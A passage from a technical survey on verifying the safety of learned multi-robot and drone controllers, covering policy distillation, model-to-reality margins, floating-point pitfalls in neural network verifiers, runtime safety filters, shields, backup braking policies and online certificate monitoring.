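Replacing the network with trees doesn't reduce the number of positions a model checker has to consider. A chain for two drones has 160,000 combinations of positions whether a tree or a network supplies the actions, and Farooq and Iqbal achieve their large reduction by treating each pair of drones separately. But distillation removes the network's memory. Farooq and Iqbal trained their drones with a recurrent algorithm, so a network's action presumably depends on a hidden state of continuous numbers, which a finite chain can't list in full. The trees instead use a short record of recent actions and rewards. Marzari and colleagues mention another option, dividing the hidden state into a finite number of values, but the model then grows exponentially with the size of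 the memory.

### A copy that covers the original

A simplified policy can give a sound result for the original if it allows every action the original might take. Gross and colleagues do this for a taxi with a fuel gauge. They group fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 and allow any action that the network would choose at any of the three. The model checker then calculates the highest and lowest probabilities over all these choices. The network's true probability lies between them because the action it would take is always among those allowed.

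Engineers could change the drones' trees in the same way, so that each leaf lists every action the network takes anywhere in that leaf's region. PRISM would then calculate the risk using the worst listed action each time, instead of treating disagreements as random. The result might be too pessimistic to meet the 1% threshold, but the copying step would no longer weaken the guarantee. Finding every action in a leaf would require checking the network exhaustively, including its possible memory states.

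Interval Markov chains apply the same idea to probabilities. Each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and the model checker uses the worst values in the ranges. In the far-and-near example, if the collision probability from "near" is only known to lie between 0.5% and 2%, the probability of a collision within 200 steps is at most about 30%.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) verifies policies that choose actions at random in continuous environments. It does this by computing an abstraction from the network itself. Gross and colleagues point out that the method relies on mixed-integer programs, which restrict the kinds of network it can handle.

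Farooq and Iqbal propose replacing each estimated action probability for the neighbouring drones with a 99% confidence interval. They expect this to raise the collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still below the threshold, but they assume intervals between 0.03 and 0.05 wide. With 87 observations, the standard interval they name is about 0.06 wide even for an action that never occurred, and almost 0.3 wide for one that occurred half the time. There would also be 240 intervals, one for each of five actions in 48 contexts, and at 99% confidence two or three of them could be expected to miss the true value. To be 99% confident in all of them at once, each would need a confidence level of about 99.996%, which would make the intervals even wider.

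More data would narrow the intervals, but they would still describe an average over each context. A drone in the same region, with the same number of neighbours at a similar distance, may behave differently depending on the messages it receives. For the bound to be sound, each interval would have to cover the drone's behaviour in every state in the context.

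## Does a proof about a model hold for deployed agents?

Even a proof about the original networks relies on a model of the team. The model specifies how the agents move, what their sensors read, when messages arrive and how a computer evaluates the networks. If the real team behaves differently from the model, the proof may not apply, even though every step is correct.

Suppose the disc robots move at up to 1 metre per second and judge their safety by the gaps they measure.

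| Difference | What the model assumes | What happens in the real team | How much gap it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled time | Safety at each check is enough | Robots keep moving between checks 0.05 s apart | 0.05 m |
| Learned or simplified dynamics | The equations predict the motion exactly | Each predicted velocity is off by up to 0.02 m/s | 0.04 m per second of prediction |
| Sensing error | Readings are exact | Each position is off by up to 0.03 m | 0.06 m |
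| Message delay | Messages arrive at once | A neighbour's reported position is 0.2 s old | 0.20 m |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Networks compute with exact real numbers | The computer rounds every result | usually far less than a millimetre |
| Agents outside the team | Every agent runs the trained policy | A person drives one of the robots | no limit, unless something limits the person |

The distances in the last column follow from the smoothness of the gap score. The score changes by at most the total distance the two robots move, and it is wrong by at most the total error in their positions, so a limit on each error becomes a limit in metres. For example, the gap can shrink and recover between two checks. If it has 0.025 seconds to shrink and the robots' combined speed is 2 metres per second, it loses at most 0.05 metres. Robots with these sensors and messages can't overlap between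 two checks if they measure a gap of at least 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.31 metres at both.

Most of that distance comes from message delay, and the distance is bounded only because the delay is. If messages can also be lost, the designer needs a rule for what an agent does when none arrive, such as braking when the latest message is more than 0.2 seconds old. Farooq and Iqbal's drones send one of 128 codes, and there is no measure of distance between an old code and the current one, so a model with delays would have to include the old codes in its state.

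Wrong readings also change what the robots do. With a policy constant of 20, a reading error of 0.03 metres can change a command by 0.6 metres per second. A proof has to cover every reading within the error bound, as ReBAR does for pairs.

### The margin for sampled time and learned dynamics

Zhou and colleagues, whose cooperative certificates appeared in the section on large teams, derive a margin that covers two of these differences. Their barrier condition limits the continuous-time rate dB_i/dt, but the verifier works in discrete steps and uses a neural network to approximate the dynamics. It therefore predicts the state one sampling period T later and checks (B_i(next) − B_i(now))/T instead. This quantity differs from the true rate because of three errors.

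- The prediction assumes a constant velocity during the step. If the state moves at a speed of at most M and the velocity has Lipschitz constant L_x, the predicted state is wrong by at most ½·L_x·M·T². For a barrier function with Lipschitz constant L_B, this adds an error of ½·T·L_B·L_x·M to the rate.
- The rate dB_i/dt also changes during the step. If its own Lipschitz constant is L_r, its average differs from its starting value by at most ½·T·L_r·M.
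- If the learned velocity is wrong by at most ε, the rate is wrong by at most L_B·ε.

The verifier must therefore prove the condition with an extra margin of

½·T·(L_B·L_x + L_r)·M + L_B·ε.

Suppose T = 0.05 seconds, the time step in their robot simulation, with L_B = 1, L_x = 2, L_r = 4, M = 1 and ε = 0.02. The three errors are then 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02, so the margin is 0.17. Halving the time step halves the first two errors but not the third, which comes from the learned model, so the margin falls to 0.095.

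The margin in the theorem is too small for teams. The theorem uses the speed of agent i alone, but its proof uses the combined speed of the agent and its neighbours. For four robots with the same speed limit, the combined speed is √4 = 2 times as large, which raises the margin to 0.32. The proof is written for the Lyapunov function V_i, which depends only on agent i's state. The barrier function also depends on the neighbours' states, although Zhou and colleagues call the barrier case completely analogous. The margin must therefore include the prediction errors for all four robots, which raises it to 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.44.

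Zhou and colleagues define ε as the largest error of the learned model at the points of a grid, but their proof uses it at every state and doesn't justify this for states between grid points. The model could be badly wrong at those states even if it is accurate at every grid point.

The covering argument can close this gap. If the true velocity has Lipschitz constant L_x and the learned one has constant L′, their difference has a constant of at most L_x + L′. In a grid with spacing Δ and m coordinates, every state lies within ½·Δ·√m of a grid point, so

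ε ≤ ε_grid + (L_x + L′)·½·Δ·√m.

Four robots with three state variables each have 12 coordinates. With L_x = L′ = 2 and a spacing of 0.1, the added term is 0.69, which raises the margin from 0.17 to 0.86. Reducing the added term to 0.02 would require a spacing of about 0.003, or about 3 × 10^30 points if each coordinate has a range of 1. The learned models in these experiments copy known equations, so a verifier could avoid the grid by bounding the difference between the equations and the network over whole cells.

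The formula also requires the true dynamics to be Lipschitz continuous, but the robots' dynamics, as written, are not. Each neighbour within sensing range adds a push of nearly constant strength, so a robot's velocity jumps when a neighbour comes into range.

If a barrier function can't meet the condition with the extra margin, the designer can require more distance instead. Suppose an ordinary flow condition fails by at most e, so that dB/dt ≥ −κB − e. Then B + e/κ satisfies the original flow condition, so it can't become negative and B never falls below −e/κ. With e = 0.17 and κ = 1, an extra gap of 0.17 metres keeps disc robots safe, provided the weaker condition also holds outside the original safe region, down to B = −0.17.

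### When rounding defeats a verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can make a verifier certify something false. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming, on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The verifier checked whether any small change to an image could change the class the network assigned to it.

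In their attack, Jia and Rinard first adjust an image's brightness until MIPVerify only just certifies it. They then use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer. Finally, they add random changes of about two parts in ten million to that image until accumulated rounding error makes the network misclassify it. The final image is still within the range that the verifier certified as safe. In PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, they found such images for every implementation of the network's convolution layers that they tested. Each implementation needed its own search because its rounding errors were different.

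These failures all occur where the certified margin is almost zero. Jia and Rinard prove that such cases always exist for a continuous network that is robust at some input of a class but doesn't assign every input to that class. Requiring a margin larger than the numerical error of both the verifier and the deployed network would rule out these failures.

A proof from a verifier with more accurate arithmetic may still not hold for the deployed network, because that network rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of adding 2^53, 1 and −2^53 in double precision, a standard number format. Adding from left to right gives 0, because the format can't represent 2^53 + 1. Cancelling the two large numbers first gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order of additions from run to run, so the same input can give different outputs.

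The paper uses this effect to build networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks correctly. The attacker must control the weights, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks behave this way.

For ordinary weights, a margin can cover the rounding. When a computer adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about n·2^(−24) times the sum of their sizes. For 64 numbers whose sizes add up to 10, that is about 0.00004, far below 0.17. The bound becomes very large when a network contains numbers such as 2^24, so it would also expose this kind of hidden behaviour. The bound assumes that the hardware rounds each addition correctly. Some fast convolution methods have larger errors and need a larger margin. A policy that picks the action with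 the highest score needs a margin between the top two scores, because even a tiny error can change which action it picks when the scores are tied.

*TorchLean* (2026) addresses the problem inside Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. It specifies the finite-precision arithmetic and attaches each result to the network's checked computation graph, so it doesn't depend on an unchecked training script or export program. In one example, outside software generates a neural controller and a Lyapunov function, and Lean checks bounds on the Lyapunov conditions over regions of inputs.

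One of its tests concerns the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, where direct calculation can produce values outside the range of single precision. The soft minimum from the section on nonsmooth conditions has the same form. If k = 100 per metre and every gap is larger than about 1.04 metres, each exponential rounds to zero and the computed soft minimum is infinite. Subtracting the smallest gap from every gap before taking exponentials, and adding it back at the end, avoids this.

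### Filtering each command

Instead of proving that a network always chooses safe commands, engineers can check each command before the robot carries it out. A barrier-based runtime filter replaces the policy's command u_π with the closest command that satisfies the flow condition. For a disc robot that sets its velocity directly, the filter solves

minimise ||u − u_π||², subject to n_j·u ≥ −κh_j/2 for every neighbour j,

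where h_j is the gap to neighbour j and n_j is the direction from that neighbour to the robot. This is a quadratic program, a small convex problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints.

With κ = 1 and a gap of 0.6 metres, the robot may approach its neighbour at up to 0.3 metres per second. If the policy commands 1 metre per second straight towards the neighbour, the filter reduces it to 0.3. If the policy commands the same speed at 60 degrees to the line between the robots, the approach speed is 0.5. The filter reduces this to 0.3 as well and leaves the sideways movement unchanged.

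This calculation uses nothing from the policy except its proposed command, so the safety proof is the same even if the network is large, has a memory or jumps between commands. But the filter relies on the measured gaps and the equations of motion, so its proof needs the same margins as any other proof about a model.

The robot has to solve the problem at every step, which can be too slow for a small processor. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) trains a neural network to approximate a formula for a safe command. The network can handle any problem with no more command variables and constraints than it was trained for, because the designer can fill the unused places with constraints that always hold. For example, a network trained for nine neighbours would also work for three. The approximation theorem applies only on a bounded region, and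 the flow condition needs an extra margin to cover the remaining error.

### Shields and backup policies

For discrete actions, the corresponding component is called a shield, which blocks actions that could lead to a violation. To build one, a designer starts with all the joint states and removes those with collisions. The designer then removes every state from which all possible joint actions lead to a removed state, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. During operation, the shield allows only joint actions that keep the team within the remaining states. Building a shield for five drones on Farooq and Iqbal's grid would mean working through about 10^13 arrangements.

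A simpler rule keeps drones out of each other's cells on that grid. A drone may enter a cell only if the cell is empty and no other drone has reserved it. A drone may always stay in place, so drones that start in different cells never share one, whatever actions their networks output. The proof doesn't require smoothness or an estimate of fidelity, but it does require every drone to have the same list of reservations, which message delays can prevent.

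Robots that take time to stop need a backup policy. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, an early method for teams, use hard braking. They call a state recoverable if braking brings the robots to rest without a collision. At each step, their algorithm

1. simulates one step of the learned policies, followed by up to 120 steps of braking;
2. allows the learned commands if every robot stops safely;
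3. otherwise switches the robots that failed to the backup policy and simulates again, because a braking robot may now be in another robot's way.

If the process gets stuck, every robot brakes. Braking is safe from any recoverable state, so by induction the team stays safe forever. The 120 steps last three seconds, exactly the time the simulated robots need to stop from their top speed.

This method checks a single simulated future at each step instead of the whole state space, and it does not require the policy to be smooth. But it assumes exactly known, deterministic dynamics and a central controller that knows every robot's state. If readings are wrong, the check has to cover all the states the robots might really be in. Smoothness helps here too, because it limits how much an initial error can grow. If the distance between two trajectories grows by at most 1% per step during braking,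 an initial error of 0.03 metres grows to at most 0.10 metres over 120 steps.

In tests with four robots and four obstacles, the learned policies alone kept the robots safe in fewer than half the cases, even though their training had penalised collisions. With the shield, every robot was safe in all 500 episodes. Groups of three robots reached their goals almost as often with the shield as without, but groups of four reached them much less often, probably because they had to brake for each other more. A simpler shield that made every robot brake whenever one was in danger did far worse, often by a factor of ten.

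*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies a similar idea to one neural network driving a car on a straight highway. It uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that a car obeying certain limits on its control is safe. The proof is symbolic and covers arbitrary parameter choices, so changing the braking strength doesn't require a new proof. Engineers can use the same limits to monitor the network's decisions and restrict it to safe ones.

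### Checking a certificate during operation

A filter is only as reliable as its barrier function, and learned barrier functions are hard to verify (see the section on barrier functions). Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check a learned barrier function only in the states the system might soon reach. At each observation, their monitor uses known limits on the commands to compute a set containing every state reachable within a lookahead period. If this set includes an unsafe state, the monitor finds the part of the barrier's boundary between the current state and the unsafe one. It then checks the linear pieces of the barrier network near that part one at a time, and issues a warning if any piece fails.

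Timing is part of the soundness proof. If the monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds, each check must finish within 0.1 seconds and look 0.2 seconds further ahead than the warning time the designer needs. The extra 0.2 seconds covers the time the check takes and the wait for the next result.

The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and 323 random starts. They report that the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the control interval of 100 milliseconds. For two small barrier networks that a conventional verifier had already proved correct, the monitor gave no warnings. Two larger networks produced more violations as the lookahead increased.

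| Lookahead | Runs with a violation, 8 hidden layers | Runs with a violation, 16 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 | 5 |
| 12 s | 63 | 68 |
| 20 s | 164 | 181 |

The conventional verifier had found no answer for the eight-layer network after two hours. (The published counts for that network are slightly inconsistent, since the runs with and without a violation at 20 seconds total 306, not 323.) The verifier needed only six seconds to show that the 16-layer network was invalid, so monitoring doesn't always find errors faster. A violation doesn't mean that the satellite was about to fail, because the enclosure includes states the satellite might never visit.

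It is unclear how the monitor checks the formal conditions, because they refer to the command that the policy would give at each state and the monitor has no access to the policy. If it checks only that some safe command exists, that does not show that the policy would choose it. The control barrier functions discussed earlier have the same limitation.

The satellite experiment involves a single controlled vehicle, and long lookahead periods would be much harder for a team. If a monitor's only information about a neighbour's future motion is that it can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared, the monitor can predict the neighbour's position to within 0.5 metres after one second, but only to within 8 metres after four. However, Henzinger and colleagues warn that with a short lookahead period, the backup may not have time to react if the system is already close to leaving its safe region.

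### When no command is allowed

A filter that solves a quadratic program assumes that some command satisfies all its constraints. In a team, the constraints for different neighbours can conflict, as they did for the robot caught between two others in the section on barrier functions, which could avoid either one but not both. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, call the set of such states a "leaky corner". They say that how to find these states without repeating the whole analysis for all the constraints together is an open problem.

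Adding a margin for model error can create new conflicts. Suppose a robot sets its velocity directly and stands between two others, with κ = 1. Without a margin, standing still always satisfies both constraints. With a margin of 0.17, standing still satisfies them only while each gap is at least 0.17 metres. If model errors let both gaps shrink to 0.1 metres, the constraints require the robot to back away from both neighbours at once.

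Choi and colleagues reduce conflicts by dividing the work into three layers. The learned policy is meant to keep each agent from coming within conflict range of several others. If an agent does, a second component selects the neighbour that needs the most urgent response, and a filter then corrects the command for that pair. They introduce the filter gradually during training, because a strict filter from the start would prevent the agents from exploring.

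They tested the method on Crazyflie drones and in simulations of dense air-taxi and delivery-drone traffic. They report that it significantly reduced conflicts, with little loss of efficiency, compared with methods that lacked these layers. This suggests that a policy can learn to avoid situations in which the constraints conflict. It doesn't prove that conflicts never occur, because the first layer is an ordinary trained network and the filter deals with only one pair at a time. Existing collision-avoidance systems for aircraft rely on a similar assumption, that an encounter involves no more than two aircraft. Traffic planning usually ensures this for airliners, but it may not for dense drone traffic.

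The guarantee for a pair also depends on cooperation. Choi and colleagues count a state as safe if the two agents can avoid a collision when both do their best. In the earlier braking example, that requires a gap of 4 metres. If the other robot keeps its speed, the first must do all the avoiding and needs 8 metres. If the other robot accelerates towards the first as hard as the first accelerates away, the closing speed never falls and no gap is large enough.

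Even when a safe command always exists, the team can stop making progress. Suppose two disc robots with the velocity filter drive straight at each other to swap places, each at 1 metre per second. Once the gap falls to 2 metres, the filter with κ = 1 limits each robot's speed to half the gap per second. Ten seconds later they are almost stationary, less than a tenth of a millimetre apart, and although they never collide, they never reach their goals either.

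A proof for a filtered team also doesn't cover the policy without the filter. The robots in the 2019 tests were safe in every episode, but with four robots and four obstacles, their networks alone failed in more than half of episodes. If a software fault disables such a filter, the earlier safety record no longer applies. Training with a filter may make the unfiltered policy less safe, since the policy can learn to rely on the filter's corrections. Engineers can measure this reliance by recording how often the filter changes a command and by testing the unfiltered networks in simulation.
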